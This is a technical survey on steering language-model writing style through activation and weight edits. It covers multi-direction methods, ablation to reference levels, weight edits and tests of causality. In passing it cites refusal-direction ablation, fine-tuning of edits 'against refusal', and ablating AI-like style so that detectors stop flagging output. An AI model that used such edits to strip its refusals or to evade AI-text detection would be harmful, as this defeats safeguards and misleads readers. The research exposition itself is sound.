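The figures for single aspects are only a rough guide. Scores between 0 and 1 with a mean of 0.82 cannot have a standard deviation much above 0.4 in a sample this small, but the paper gives 0.487 for the perspective aspect. Its calculation may differ from the formula it states.

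After the researchers removed the shared direction, 60% of the pairs had negative cosines. The directions for perspective and structure pointed against those for syntax and vocabulary. The method produces some of this pattern by itself, so the results are not clear evidence that an author's style has a common core and several parts that conflict. All six directions start from the same original text. If the original and the rewrites were unrelated vectors of equal length, subtracting each rewrite from the original would still give directions with a cosine of 0.5. The same model also wrote every rewrite, so the shared direction may partly represent the difference between human prose and this model's prose. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that the model could have contributed to the shared direction.

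The remainders oppose each other for a similar reason. If the shared direction is close to the average of the six, the remainders sum to nearly zero, and vectors that sum to zero must point against each other on average.

A plain average of two style directions keeps the part they share but can cancel the parts that differ. Suppose the direction for tone is (2, 1) and the one for structure is (2, −1), where the first coordinate is the shared part. Their average is (2, 0), which keeps the shared part and loses both remainders. If the directions are instead (2, 2) and (2, −1), the average is (2, 0.5), which keeps only a quarter of the larger remainder.

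The researchers used a merging method that gives more weight to larger entries. In the last example, the second coordinates are 2 and −1, so they get weights of 2/3 and 1/3, and their weighted average is 1 instead of the plain average of 0.5. (A further weight depends on how well each direction agrees with the others.) Like plain averaging, this method cancels remainders that are equal and opposite. It also works coordinate by coordinate, so its result depends on the choice of coordinates, which is arbitrary.

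The researchers used edits to test whether the remainders have anything to do with style, since geometry can't show this. With the shared direction alone, at a strength of 0.5, the style score was 0.267. Adding the merged remainders raised it to 0.339, and subtracting them lowered it to 0.153. The added and subtracted vectors have the same length, so the gap between these two scores is good evidence that the remainders point towards the author's style. Without the shared direction, the remainders scored −0.166, compared with −0.196 for the unedited model in another of the paper's tests. The remainders seem to do little by themselves but to refine the style once the shared direction has produced it.

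The benefit of combining aspects is harder to judge. At a strength of 0.4, the shared direction alone scored 0.088 and the merged directions scored 0.287. But the shared direction alone scored 0.267 at a strength of 0.5, so the merged directions' higher score at 0.4 may come partly from their longer vector. When the strength was tuned for each text, merging four aspects scored 0.485, averaging them scored 0.442, and the figurative direction alone scored 0.463. Figurative language and tone together scored 0.483, and merging all the aspects scored only 0.388.

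By contrast, a single direction from a comparison with neutral rewrites scored only 0.055. In this test, the choice of texts to contrast mattered far more than the number of directions. The figurative direction may also have done well because about half of its rewrites changed some other aspect of the text at least as much as its figurative language.

Tran and colleagues expected several aspects to help less with formality, which they treat as a single attribute. Their results support this only when Llama made informal text formal, where the similarity to the target style (here on a scale from 0 to 1) was 0.563 with one direction and 0.568 with merged aspects. When Llama made formal text informal, the merged aspects raised the score from 0.457 to 0.772, a larger gain than it showed on the Reddit authors. This may be because there are more ways to be informal, such as slang, dropped capitals,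 abbreviations and strings of exclamation marks, and few writers use all of them.

### A subspace with separate strengths

Merging directions into one vector fixes their proportions for every token. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Dressing Up LLM*, keep the directions separate and set a strength for each as the model generates text. Their method, DRESS, changes the residual stream indirectly. It edits the outputs of attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention block, before the block adds them to the stream.

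They worked with the styles of Shakespeare's plays and of the dialogue in *Dream of the Red Chamber*, an 18th-century Chinese novel. Each training set had about 4,100 questions, each with one answer in the target style and one in ordinary modern language. Some of the old-style answers came from the works, and GPT-4 wrote modern versions of them. The rest began as ordinary chatbot answers, which GPT-4 rewrote in the old style.

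To choose where to edit, the researchers trained a probe on every head in Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat and kept the 64 heads whose probes best separated old-style answers from ordinary ones. For each pair of answers, they subtracted the ordinary answer's activation in each of these heads from the old-style answer's. They then applied singular value decomposition to each head's differences to find perpendicular directions, ordered by how much of the differences each accounts for. The first 16, $v_1$ to $v_{16}$, span the head's style subspace.

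During writing, DRESS adds $\alpha_i v_i$ to the head's output $u$ for each of the 16 directions, with

$$\alpha_i = \lambda\,(1+\gamma_i)\,\beta_i, \qquad \beta_i = \bar\delta \cdot v_i, \qquad \gamma_i = \cos(\bar u^{+} - u,\; v_i)$$

Here $\bar\delta$ is the mean of the paired differences, $\bar u^{+}$ is the average output over texts in the target style, and $\lambda$ is the overall strength, which the researchers set to 3. The number $\beta_i$ is how far the style shifts the average along $v_i$. The factor $\gamma_i$ is meant to strengthen the edit when the current token is still short of the target along that direction, and weaken it when the token has gone past the target.

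This works only if $\beta_i$ is positive. The decomposition does not determine the sign of each $v_i$, so one should first flip any direction with a negative $\beta_i$, or the adjustment will go the wrong way. The adjustment is also fairly small, because the squares of the 16 cosines add up to at most 1. If the cosines are of similar size, each changes the strength of its direction by at most a quarter.

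Multiplying by $\beta_i$ corrects the weakness of principal components described in the previous section, where the first component was topic instead of formality. DRESS would also find the topic direction, but the mean difference has no topic component, so $\beta_i$ is zero and the method doesn't change the topic. However, it also doesn't change any feature of a style that goes up in some texts and down in others. In the example of reports and speeches, the second direction, (1, −1), would have a strength of zero for every token. Sixteen directions can therefore still miss variety within a style.

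The researchers also tested DRESS with $\gamma_i$ fixed at zero. All the strengths are then constants, and the 16 vectors add up to one fixed vector per head. This version is really a single-direction edit, using the difference of means without the part that lies outside the subspace. Comparing it with the full method shows what is gained when the strengths can change separately:

| Method | *Red Chamber*: overall score | *Red Chamber*: GPT-4 rating | Shakespeare: overall score | Shakespeare: GPT-4 rating |
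|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, six whole layers | 15.5 | 5.63 | 23.9 | 8.26 |
| Prompt with three examples | 22.7 | 7.48 | 25.9 | 8.58 |
| One probe direction per selected head | 21.8 | 7.64 | 25.5 | 8.60 |
| DRESS, fixed strengths | 23.8 | 7.71 | 26.9 | 8.63 |
| DRESS, changing strengths | 29.1 | 7.96 | 28.9 | 8.85 |

The overall score is the product of three measures: the share of responses that a classifier assigns to the target style, their similarity in meaning to the unedited responses, and their fluency. For *Red Chamber*, changing strengths raised the share in the target style from 89% to 97% and improved fluency, while similarity in meaning stayed at about 71%. GPT-4's ratings, on a scale from 0 to 10, improved much less, by about a quarter of a point for each style.

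No version varied the strength of a single direction from token to token, so some of the gain may come from the variation in strength rather than the number of directions.

The 16-dimensional edit did reasonably well with less data than one would expect it to need. With 1% of the *Red Chamber* training set, about 40 pairs, the full method still had an overall score of 24.7, slightly better than fixed strengths with all the data.

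### Axes for a single prompt

All the methods above need a target style. Mallavarapu and Gu (2026), in *DimSteer*, look instead for the ways in which a model's responses to one prompt already differ. Their system samples 30 responses from Qwen3.5-4B, averages the layer 21 states over each response, and finds the first three principal components of the 30 averages. A second language model reads the responses at the two ends of each component and gives it a label. The writer then sees up to three labelled sliders. Moving a slider to $\alpha_k$ changes each new token's state $h$ to

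$$h' = h + \lVert h\rVert \sum_k \alpha_k v_k$$

where $v_k$ is the slider's direction and $\alpha_k$ runs from −1.5 to 1.5. At either end, a slider adds a vector longer than the state itself.

A request for an urgent message about a crashed system produced sliders for urgency, formality and directness. A request to describe a night market produced sliders labelled "vivid", "sensational" and "atmosphere". The labels overlap even though the directions are perpendicular, so perpendicular directions don't have to match qualities that a reader would call independent.

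All 16 participants in a study agreed that the sliders covered things they wanted to adjust, and 15 said they would not have thought to ask for the same changes in a prompt. They were less sure that each slider changed only what its label described, with a median rating of 4.5 out of 7. Five participants added their own slider, for which the system computed a difference of means from contrasting descriptions.

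An earlier test of the same procedure compared its axes with 245 changes that eight people had requested for 20 prompts. Of the two leading axes for each prompt, 73% matched a requested change, but on average they covered only 44% of the requests, so two axes are too few to cover what writers want to change. The axes also measure how responses differ from each other rather than how far they are from a target. For example, if every response to a prompt is equally polished, polish won't appear among the axes, even if the writer wants to remove it.

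*Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) compares two ways of finding directions for the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). Regression on trait scores gave a different direction for each trait, while the directions from singular value decomposition tended to coincide across traits and, at the last token, were almost perpendicular to the regression directions. The largest differences between states, which singular value decomposition picks out, apparently had little to do with the traits.

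### Traits and roles

Work on personality gives some idea of how many dimensions a range of styles might need. In 2025, Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which are directions found automatically from the description of a trait. As *PERSONA* (2026) describes the procedure, a language model writes five pairs of opposing system prompts, forty questions that should bring out the trait, and instructions for scoring it from 0 to 100. Half of the questions are used to find the direction and half to validate it. The vector is the difference between the mean activations for responses that express the trait and those for responses that suppress it, taken at the layer where it works best.

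Adding a negative multiple of a trait's vector suppresses the trait, and vectors for different traits can be added together, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). *PERSONA* uses ten vectors, one for each end of five personality traits. If a single direction fully represented each trait, five vectors would be enough, because the introversion vector would be the extraversion vector reversed.

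Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, did this on a much larger scale, with 275 roles, including editor, jester, ghost and hive. They asked Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B the same 240 questions under five prompts for each role, which gave 1,200 responses per role. An LLM judge discarded responses that didn't fit the role. The researchers averaged the middle-layer states of the rest, separately for full and partial role-play, which gave 377 to 463 vectors per model.

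Depending on the model, 4 to 19 principal components accounted for 70% of the variance among these vectors, a very small number for hundreds of characters. This doesn't show that 19 dimensions are enough to describe a model's prose, because averaging over many responses removes most of what distinguishes one response from another, and the 70% threshold leaves out the rarer differences. On ordinary chat responses, the role components explained only 19 to 34% of the variance in the states. Lu and colleagues think the rest probably concerns content and syntax, and syntax is part of style.

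The first component was nearly the same in all three models, and its ordering of the roles correlated above 0.92 between any two of them. It ran from characters such as bards and ghosts to roles such as reviewer and consultant. The third component was nearly unrelated between Gemma and the other two models. The researchers also computed a simpler direction, which they call the Assistant Axis, by subtracting the average over the fully played roles from the model's average state as its usual self. Its cosine similarity with the first component was above 0.71 at the middle layer of each model.

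Moving the models along a single direction changed their usual manner but did not determine what replaced it. When the researchers pushed them far from the assistant end of the axis, Llama and Gemma wrote mystical, poetic prose, while Qwen often invented a human life for itself, with a birthplace and years of professional experience. Many ways of writing are unlike an assistant's, and choosing among them takes further directions. The axis is also relevant to imitation because, in simulated conversations, requests for a specific authorial voice, such as a rougher and more ironic one, were among the messages that moved the models away from the assistant end.

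### How many directions to edit

The strongest practical argument for a single direction is that it takes less data to estimate. In the noise model from the previous section, accuracy depends on $k^2/n$, where $k$ is the length of the noise relative to the true difference and $n$ is the number of pairs. A second direction with half the effect of the first has twice the $k$, so it needs four times as many pairs for the same accuracy. The role vectors suggest that later components are also less likely to carry over to another model.

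One direction is also easier to control. Trying five strengths takes five runs for one direction, but trying every combination of those strengths for four directions takes 625. DRESS avoids this search by computing the directions' relative strengths from the data and tuning only $\lambda$, but a mistake in the formula or the training pairs then affects every direction.

Using more directions also makes the edit larger. Four perpendicular directions, each at strength 1, add up to a vector of length 2. If that works better than one direction at strength 1, the extra length may be the reason. Researchers can compare the two fairly by giving both edits the same total length, or by finding the best strength for each and comparing the results at equal fluency.

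The case for several directions is strongest when the parts of a style vary separately, as they do in an individual's prose. Someone can be blunt and still use elaborate metaphors, and a direction averaged over many blunt writers won't capture that person's metaphors. The results on authors still support using only a few, since two aspects did about as well as four, and using all of them did worse than using the best one alone.

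It is sensible to start with one direction from a carefully matched contrast set, find its best strength, and then score each feature of the style separately. If the vocabulary is already overdone but the sentences are still too short, more strength will only make the vocabulary worse, so a second direction for sentence length is worth trying. The second direction should be kept only if it improves texts that were not used to find it.

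One direction is often enough for a broad attribute such as cheerfulness. An author's style may justify two or three if there are enough texts to estimate them.

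## Ways to edit a style direction

Once researchers have a unit direction $v$ for a style, they can change the state $h$ while the model writes, by adding a multiple of $v$, removing the component of $h$ along $v$, or setting that component to a chosen value. They can also change the model's matrices once, before it writes anything. The choice depends mostly on whether they want to add the style or remove it.

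The examples in this section add a third dimension to the earlier one, using the state $h = (2, 1, 3)$ and the direction $v = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$. The component of $h$ along $v$ is still 2. If $v$ stands for formality, $h$ might come from a fairly formal sentence. A second state, $g = (1, -2, 3)$, has a component of −1 and might come from an informal sentence.

### Adding a multiple of the direction

Activation addition uses the formula

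$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

where $\alpha$ is the strength. With $\alpha = 1.5$, the state $h$ becomes $(2.9, 2.2, 3)$ and its component rises from 2 to 3.5. The component of $g$ rises from −1 to 0.5. Both rise by 1.5 because the formula adds the same vector whatever the state is. This makes addition the natural choice for a style that the model would not otherwise use, since it works even when the component is zero. The drawback is that a sentence that is already very formal gets the same push as a casual one.

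A strength of 1.5 means little without its unit. Konen and colleagues multiply a raw difference of means by their strength, without scaling it to length one. *Steering Awareness* (2025) also leaves its vectors unscaled and notes that their length depends on the data. A strength of 2 in one such study can therefore be a larger edit than a strength of 10 in another. The clearest unit is the length of the state. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026) adds emotion directions at 1%, 2.5% and 5% of that length, whereas the sliders in *DimSteer* go up to 150%. In the example, $h$ has a length of 3.74, so adding $1.5v$ is an edit of 40% of that length.

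Addition usually makes the state longer. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) describes an alternative called COAST, which keeps the length fixed and sets the cosine between the state and the direction to a chosen value. In the example, the simplest way to raise the cosine from 0.53 to 0.8 is to rotate $h$ towards $v$, which increases the component along $v$ to 2.99 and shrinks the rest of the state by 29%. Addition can also shrink the rest of the state, because most models rescale the state before passing it to each block. After adding $1.5v$ and rescaling, the rest is 21% smaller. This shrinkage is one reason why strong edits damage the text.

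### Removing the component

Directional ablation subtracts some or all of the component that the state already has:

$$h' = h - \alpha (h \cdot v)\, v$$

This multiplies the component by $1 - \alpha$. At strength $\alpha = 1$, the component disappears and $h$ becomes $(0.8, -0.6, 3)$. The table compares several edits, including ablation to a reference level $c$, which the next part explains.

| Edit | New value of $h$ | Component of $h$ (was 2) | Component of $g$ (was −1) |
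|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, $\alpha = 1.5$ | (2.9, 2.2, 3) | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| Ablation, $\alpha = 0.5$ | (1.4, 0.2, 3) | 1 | −0.5 |
| Ablation, $\alpha = 1$ | (0.8, −0.6, 3) | 0 | 0 |
| Ablation, $\alpha = 1.5$ | (0.2, −1.4, 3) | −1 | 0.5 |
| Ablation, $\alpha = -0.5$ | (2.6, 1.8, 3) | 3 | −1.5 |
| Ablation to $c = 0.5$, $\alpha = 1$ | (1.1, −0.2, 3) | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Ablation, unlike addition, changes different states by different amounts. Full ablation lowers the component of $h$ by 2 but raises that of $g$ by 1, so it removes the difference in formality between the two sentences. Ablation suits a style that is strong in some sentences and absent from others, because the edit is large only where the component is large.

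Ablation with a strength above 1 reverses the component's sign. At 1.5, the formal state moves to −1 and the informal one to 0.5, so raising the strength to remove more of a style can produce its opposite. Dang and Ngo (2026) point out in *Centered Ablation* that a negative strength amplifies the component. This moves the informal state further from formality, so amplification is no substitute for addition.

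Ablating a direction at a single layer often has little effect, because later layers can add the component back. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) therefore removes a direction computed at layer 40 from all 80 layers of the model. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of editing methods, similarly applies ablation to every token, at the input of every layer and at the output of every attention and feed-forward block. Its main version of activation addition edits only one layer, and only the tokens after the user's instruction.

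Repeating the edit removes more of the component at partial strength, but not at full strength, where the first edit already removes all of it. Suppose the original token vector contributes 1 to the component, an attention block adds 0.4 and a feed-forward block adds 0.6. Halving each contribution once leaves a total of 1. Halving the stream's accumulated component after each contribution leaves 0.525, because the earlier contributions are halved again each time. Over 20 repetitions, even a strength of 0.25 would reduce an early contribution to 0.3% of its original size.

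Anand and colleagues ablated AI-like style at the points where blocks write to the residual stream. They found that a strength of 0.25 had a large effect on how often detectors classed the output as AI-written, while higher strengths increasingly harmed fluency and relevance. If their edit acted on the whole stream at each of those points, its effect compounded, and the total edit was much stronger than a single edit at 0.25.

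### Ablating to a reference level

Full ablation assumes that a component of zero means the style is absent. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) argues that this assumption is unjustified. The states of neutral text may have a component well above or below zero. Zero is then an unusual value, and removing the component does more than remove the style.

Dang and Ngo's measurements suggest that this problem occurs in practice. After the last layer, a model's states cluster around one shared direction, far from the origin. In the three models where they measured this, the average state for ordinary requests had an absolute cosine similarity of 0.83 to 0.99 with the average over all states. If a style direction overlaps with this shared direction, the states for every text will have a sizeable component along the style direction, whatever the text's style.

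The remedy is to choose a reference level $c$ and remove only the difference from it:

$$h' = h - \alpha (h \cdot v - c)\, v$$

With $c = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 1$, the state $h$ becomes $(1.1, -0.2, 3)$, and every other state also gets a component of 0.5 along the direction. Usually $c$ is the average component over neutral texts. If neutral prose averages 5 along the formality direction and formal prose averages 7, ablating to 5 moves formal prose by 2 and leaves neutral prose about where it was. Ablating to zero would move formal prose by 7 and neutral prose by 5.

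The same formula can also add a style. Setting $c$ to 7 gives every state the level typical of formal prose, without pushing sentences that are already formal any further. But at full strength the edit also removes the variation between tokens, some of which may be part of the style. At lower strengths the component becomes $(1-\alpha)(h \cdot v) + \alpha c$, which keeps some of that variation.

Dang and Ngo propose changing the direction instead. They subtract from $v$ its component along the average neutral state and rescale the result to length one, so that neutral text already has a component near zero. The new direction separates the two groups of texts less well. If the original direction has an overlap (the absolute cosine) of $\omega$ with the average neutral state, the new one keeps a fraction $\sqrt{1-\omega^2}$ of the separation, which is 90% for an overlap of 0.44. But the edit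 no longer responds to changes in the size of the shared part, which ablation to a reference level would treat as changes in style.

Ablation to the neutral average is a sensible default for removing a style. It needs only one extra number, and if that number is close to zero, the result is nearly the same as with plain ablation.

### Changing the weights

Each attention and feed-forward block ends by multiplying some vector $z$ by a matrix $W$ and adding the result, $Wz$, to the residual stream. A weight edit changes what the matrix writes along $v$:

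$$W' = W \pm \alpha\, v v^{\top} W$$

The edit multiplies the component of the matrix's output along the style direction by $1 - \alpha$ if the sign is minus and by $1 + \alpha$ if it is plus. The model then runs at its normal speed with no further intervention.

*Steer2Edit* (2026) breaks edits of this kind into three parts: the output direction the edit changes, the input direction that determines how strongly it responds to each $z$, and an overall strength. Here the output direction is $v$ and the input direction is $W^{\top} v$. The dot product of $W^{\top} v$ with $z$ equals the dot product of $v$ with $Wz$, which is the amount the matrix was already writing along $v$. So if the matrix writes nothing along $v$, the plus sign adds nothing, and if it writes a negative amount, the plus sign makes it more negative. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) write in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation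 Steering?* that amplification cannot induce a feature that isn't already present.

Their experiment on brevity fits this account. They computed a direction from prompts that asked for brief answers and prompts that called for long ones, and amplified it in the weights of five chat models. The test prompts also asked for a very brief summary, so brevity was already present for the edit to amplify. The average answer length fell from 107.8 tokens to 60.7. They had to tune a separate strength for each layer because a uniform strength of 1 produced degenerate text in preliminary tests.

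A weight edit that subtracts the component along $v$ can match activation ablation exactly. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024) proves this in an appendix. Suppose the stream has no component along $v$ before a block adds $Wz$. Ablating the stream after the addition then changes only the new part, from $Wz$ to $Wz - v(v \cdot Wz)$, which is what the edited matrix would have added. The same argument applies to each later block.

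For this to work, the edit has to cover everything that writes to the stream, including the token embeddings (the tokens' original vectors), any position embeddings, and any bias vectors that the blocks add along with $Wz$. If the edit leaves out the embeddings, the stream starts with some of the component and keeps it. The match also fails at partial strengths if the activation edit acts on the whole stream repeatedly, as in the example of 1 against 0.525. And it fails in models such as Gemma 2, which rescale each block's output coordinate by coordinate before adding it to the stream, because the rescaling can bring back some of the component.

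Addition can be permanent too, because adding $\alpha v$ is equivalent to changing a bias, as *Why Steering Works* (2026) shows. If the edit applies to every token, anyone can build it into the model by changing a bias at the right place, or by adding one if the model has none there. Glass and colleagues say that addition can't be absorbed into the weights, but this is true only of matrices, which multiply their input and can't add a constant. An edit whose strength or direction varies in a more complicated way usually has to run alongside the model. *WAQS* (2026) notes that recomputing a direction from a nonlinear probe at each step brings back the extra computation that a fixed edit avoids.

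### A weight edit tested on eight styles

Xu and Sheng ran the broadest test of weight edits for style. For each style, they computed a single direction from their 10,000 instructions and applied it to the output matrices of every block, mainly in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The eight styles were happy, sad, concise, verbose, poetic, rap, Chinese and French. The last two are languages, which are probably easier to recognise in the output than the other styles.

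The researchers searched for a strength between 0.5 and 1.9 for each style, and the best values were all between 1.1 and 1.4. For the final test they used 320 other prompts. GPT-4 scored the quality of each response from 1 to 10 and judged whether it showed the style. For comparison, they also tried a system prompt and direct preference optimisation (DPO), a form of fine-tuning on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, with 10,000 training examples for each style. The results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct were:

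| Method | Quality, eight styles | Adherence, eight styles | Quality, poetic | Adherence, poetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 7.89 | 0 | 7.85 | 0 |
| System prompt | 7.62 | 0.99 | 7.58 | 0.97 |
| DPO | 7.71 | 0.82 | 7.93 | 0.89 |
| Weight edit, strength 1.0 | 5.23 | 0.45 | 5.15 | 0.42 |
| Weight edit, best strength | 7.13 | 0.95 | 7.17 | 0.92 |
| Weight edit, then DPO | 7.95 | 0.96 | 8.12 | 0.97 |

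In Xu and Sheng's results for single styles, the system prompt scored higher than the edit on both quality (7.62 against 7.13) and style adherence (0.99 against 0.95). The edit had higher adherence only when they combined two styles. They nevertheless write that the edit matches system prompts in quality and has "substantially higher style adherence".

The results at a strength of 1.0 are odd. With the plus sign, that strength doubles what each matrix writes along the direction, and the best strengths multiply it by 2.1 to 2.4. Such a small increase should not raise adherence from 45% to 95%, and it should lower quality, yet quality rises by almost two points. The adherence figures would make more sense if the edit had subtracted the component. Ordinary text may have a negative component along a style direction, as the informal state $g$ does. Subtracting at a strength of 1.0 would then bring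 it to zero, about halfway to the style, and a higher strength would make it positive and produce the style. This is a guess, since the paper says the plus sign strengthens a style, and it would not explain the low quality at 1.0.

The scores are rather lenient. GPT-4 was told to answer "no" only if a response clearly lacked the style. It was also told to consider adherence as one factor in quality, so the two measures overlap. The sample responses vary a lot. The pessimistic one is convincing, with its reference to "the inevitable heat death of the universe". The concise one has 73 words, although the prompt behind that direction set a limit of 50. The optimistic one reads like an ordinary assistant's introduction, and the rap uses "mic's best friend" six times in a few lines.

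The edit only slightly lowered the models' scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct lost at most 1.2 points on six of the seven tests. Each lost 3.4 points on the seventh, TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Xu and Sheng suggest that the edit makes the models slightly more likely to state unverified claims confidently.

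### Combining styles

Activation addition can combine two styles by adding both vectors, $h' = h + \alpha_1 v_1 + \alpha_2 v_2$. The strengths $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ may need to be lower than for either style alone, because style directions often overlap. If the cosine between $v_1$ and $v_2$ is 0.6, the component along $v_1$ rises by $\alpha_1 + 0.6\,\alpha_2$.

Removing two overlapping directions one after the other doesn't remove both. In the running example, full ablation along $v$ gives $(0.8, -0.6, 3)$. Then removing a second direction, $w = (1, 0, 0)$, gives $(0, -0.6, 3)$, which again has a component along $v$, of −0.48. The solution is to find perpendicular directions that span the same subspace as $v$ and $w$ and remove the components along all of them, which gives $(0, 0, 3)$. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* removes a subspace of emotions this way and compares the result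 with removing random seven-dimensional subspaces.

Xu and Sheng combine styles by adding their directions with chosen weights, $r = \sum_j \lambda_j v_j$, and using $r$ in place of $v$ in the weight edit. This differs from editing with each direction separately. Suppose pessimism and poetry have perpendicular directions, $v_1$ and $v_2$, and a matrix writes 1 unit of pessimism and no poetry. Separate edits with the plus sign would amplify the pessimism and add no poetry. The combined edit, with $r = v_1 + v_2$, would add equal amounts of both. It would have no effect if the matrix wrote equal and opposite amounts of the two. One should also rescale $r$ to length one, which Xu and Sheng's formula doesn't do, because otherwise the edit in this example would be twice as strong.

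The combinations worked well. Pessimistic and poetic together scored 7.36 for quality and 0.95 for adherence, and emoji and poetic together scored 7.12 and 0.92. A system prompt for mixed styles scored higher for quality, at 7.55, but only 0.75 for adherence. This is the best evidence in the paper for choosing an edit over a prompt, but it comes from only two combinations, and it's unclear from the results which one the prompt asked for.

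*First-Order Steering* (Kunda, Kurz and colleagues, 2026) describes another way to combine behaviours. In earlier work it cites, researchers merged the weight changes from several fine-tuned models and kept each model's behaviour with high accuracy. Kunda, Kurz and colleagues convert such weight changes into vectors for activation addition, and report more accurate control of single and combined behaviours than existing activation-editing methods. Their method requires fine-tuning the models first.

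### Compared with prompting and fine-tuning

The practical differences between these methods are easiest to see side by side:

| Method | Preparation | Cost while running | How to undo it | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Write the instructions | Space in the context, and time to process it | Delete the prompt | Any model, including through an online service |
| Activation edit | Record states, choose a layer and strength | A few vector operations per token | Set the strength to zero | Software that can change the model's states |
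| Weight edit | Record states, choose a layer and strength | None | Restore the original weights | The model's weights |
| Fine-tuning | Collect examples and train | None, once the changes are merged | Restore the original weights | The weights, or a provider's training service |

An activation edit is the easiest to adjust. One copy of the model can write in a different style for each user, and the strength of the edit can change partway through a text. A weight edit needs a separate copy of the model for each style, but it works in any software that runs the model. Neither is available to someone who can only send prompts to a closed model.

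How well prompting works depends a lot on the model and the prompt. Konen and colleagues added "Write the answer in a [...] manner" to their prompts for Alpaca-7B, filling the gap with a word such as "positive", and found only a minimal effect on sentiment. Activation addition had a clear effect and allowed finer gradations than words like "very" or "extremely". Xu and Sheng used detailed system prompts with a newer model and reached 99% adherence. A good prompt is therefore the baseline that other methods need to outperform for a single named style in a recent chat model.

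Xu and Sheng argue that prompts fail in long conversations. They ran chats of up to 40 turns in a context window of 8,192 tokens and deleted the oldest text when the window filled up. At about turn 36 this deleted the system prompt, and adherence to the style dropped to zero. Repeating the prompt at every turn kept the style but took up 40% of the window, which was full by turn 23. With the weight edit, adherence stayed above 98% throughout. However, the drop to zero comes from the deletion rule. An application can keep the system prompt and delete only old conversation, which takes up the length of one prompt in the window.

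Prompts are also better for anything specific. When Xu and Sheng tried to create "a botanist specializing in subtropical orchids" by editing weights, the output was inconsistent and lacked the expertise that a prompt could bring out. They conclude that such edits can only activate patterns the model learned in training. Fine-tuning can teach new patterns, and in their results it also repaired some of the damage from editing. DPO after the edit raised quality from 7.13 to 7.95 and kept adherence at 0.96.

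Further training can reverse an edit's effect on style while leaving the edit to the weights almost intact. Glass and colleagues trained their five brevity-edited models on a general set of instructions and answers, and the average response grew from 60.7 tokens to 68.6. Three models stayed as brief as before or became briefer, but SOLAR-10.7B went from 72.1 tokens to 128.2, slightly above its length before the edit. Training with a reward model instead left the average almost unchanged, at 59.4. Across all their runs, which also included edits against refusal, training reversed less than 1% of the change to the weights, so SOLAR must have become wordy again in some other way. Inspecting the matrices would not have revealed this, so anyone who trains an edited model further should measure its style again afterwards.

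## Testing that the direction causes the style

If a model writes ornate prose when a researcher adds a direction for it, that alone doesn't show that the direction causes the style. Any large disturbance might change the model's usual style. The researcher may have tried twenty settings and kept one that worked by chance, or the judge may treat long answers as ornate. Researchers need further experiments to rule out these explanations.

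### The list of tests

A claim that a direction causes a style should pass five tests:

1. The direction is sufficient: adding it produces the style, and more strength gives more of the style until the text breaks down.
2. It is at least partly necessary: removing it reduces the style.
3. Edits of the same size along random directions do not have these effects.
4. The effects also occur on prompts that played no part in computing the direction or choosing the layer and strength.
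5. An instrument that played no part in choosing the direction also detects the change.

Subtracting a direction as well as adding it helps show whether the direction controls the behaviour. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, edited seven behaviours in four chat models and had an LLM judge score free answers for three of the behaviours on a scale from 0 to 4. Adding the hallucination direction raised the average score from 1.86 to about 2.08, but so did subtracting it, so the edit probably just made the models less accurate. For sycophancy, subtracting the direction lowered the score from 2.29 to 1.35 and adding it raised the score to 2.77, as expected.

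A single random direction is a weak control because it may have an effect of its own. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), the one random direction lowered the measured outcome by 6.6 percentage points at a strength of 16 and by 7.8 points at 32. The direction under study had effects of 18 to 34 points relative to the random one, which were large enough to distinguish, but a weaker direction's effects might not have been.

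Raj used 20 random directions of equal length for each of 109 settings, along with two stricter controls. One computes the direction from the same pairs of texts after swapping the two sides in a random half of them. The other scales random directions until they disturb the model's predictions on unrelated prompts as much as the real edit does. On held-out multiple-choice questions, the real directions moved the probability of the target answer by 0.124 on average, while all three controls moved it by close to zero. None of these controls can detect a confound such as text length, because swapping sides at random removes the difference in length along with the difference in style.

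Held-out prompts may matter even more for measuring side effects than for measuring the target behaviour. Raj's average gain was almost the same on the questions used to choose the settings (0.125) as on new ones. But of the 24 settings chosen because they lowered scores by at most one percentage point on each of three standard tests, only 9 stayed within that limit on new questions. Some of the other 15 may have failed only because Raj applied the limit to the lower end of a confidence interval.

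### A study that ran most of the tests

*From Behavior to Mechanism* is a good model for designing such tests, although the behaviour it edits is a choice about what to do rather than a style of doing it. The study gave Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct 100 everyday requests, such as one to comfort a friend whose father had just died. The model responded to 42 of them by asking for clarification. The study classes this as derailing, which it defines as any response that goes off task or does not clearly comply, refuse or offer an alternative.

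A panel of language models labelled the responses without being shown which model had written them. The researcher split the requests in half. Using one half, the researcher took the layer 40 states at the last token of each prompt and computed the difference between the mean for requests that led to derailing and the mean for those that did not. The tests used the other half.

Adding the direction at strengths of −12, −6, −3, 0, 3, 6 and 12 gave derailing rates of 0, 4, 16, 40, 50, 60 and 86%. This steady rise is stronger evidence that the direction causes derailing than a change at a single strength would be. The responses stayed fluent even though the largest edits were about as long as the state at that layer, which has a typical length of 12.1.

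For the removal test, the researcher ablated the direction at every layer, then exchanged the two halves and repeated the whole procedure. The table shows how many of the 50 test requests led to derailing:

| Test half | No edit | Derailing direction removed | Random direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 21 | 9 | 19 |
| Second | 23 | 5 | 23 |

In the first half, 14 responses stopped derailing and 2 started. In the second, 18 stopped and none started. Removing the random direction changed the wording of 42 and 44 of the 50 responses but had hardly any effect on derailing.

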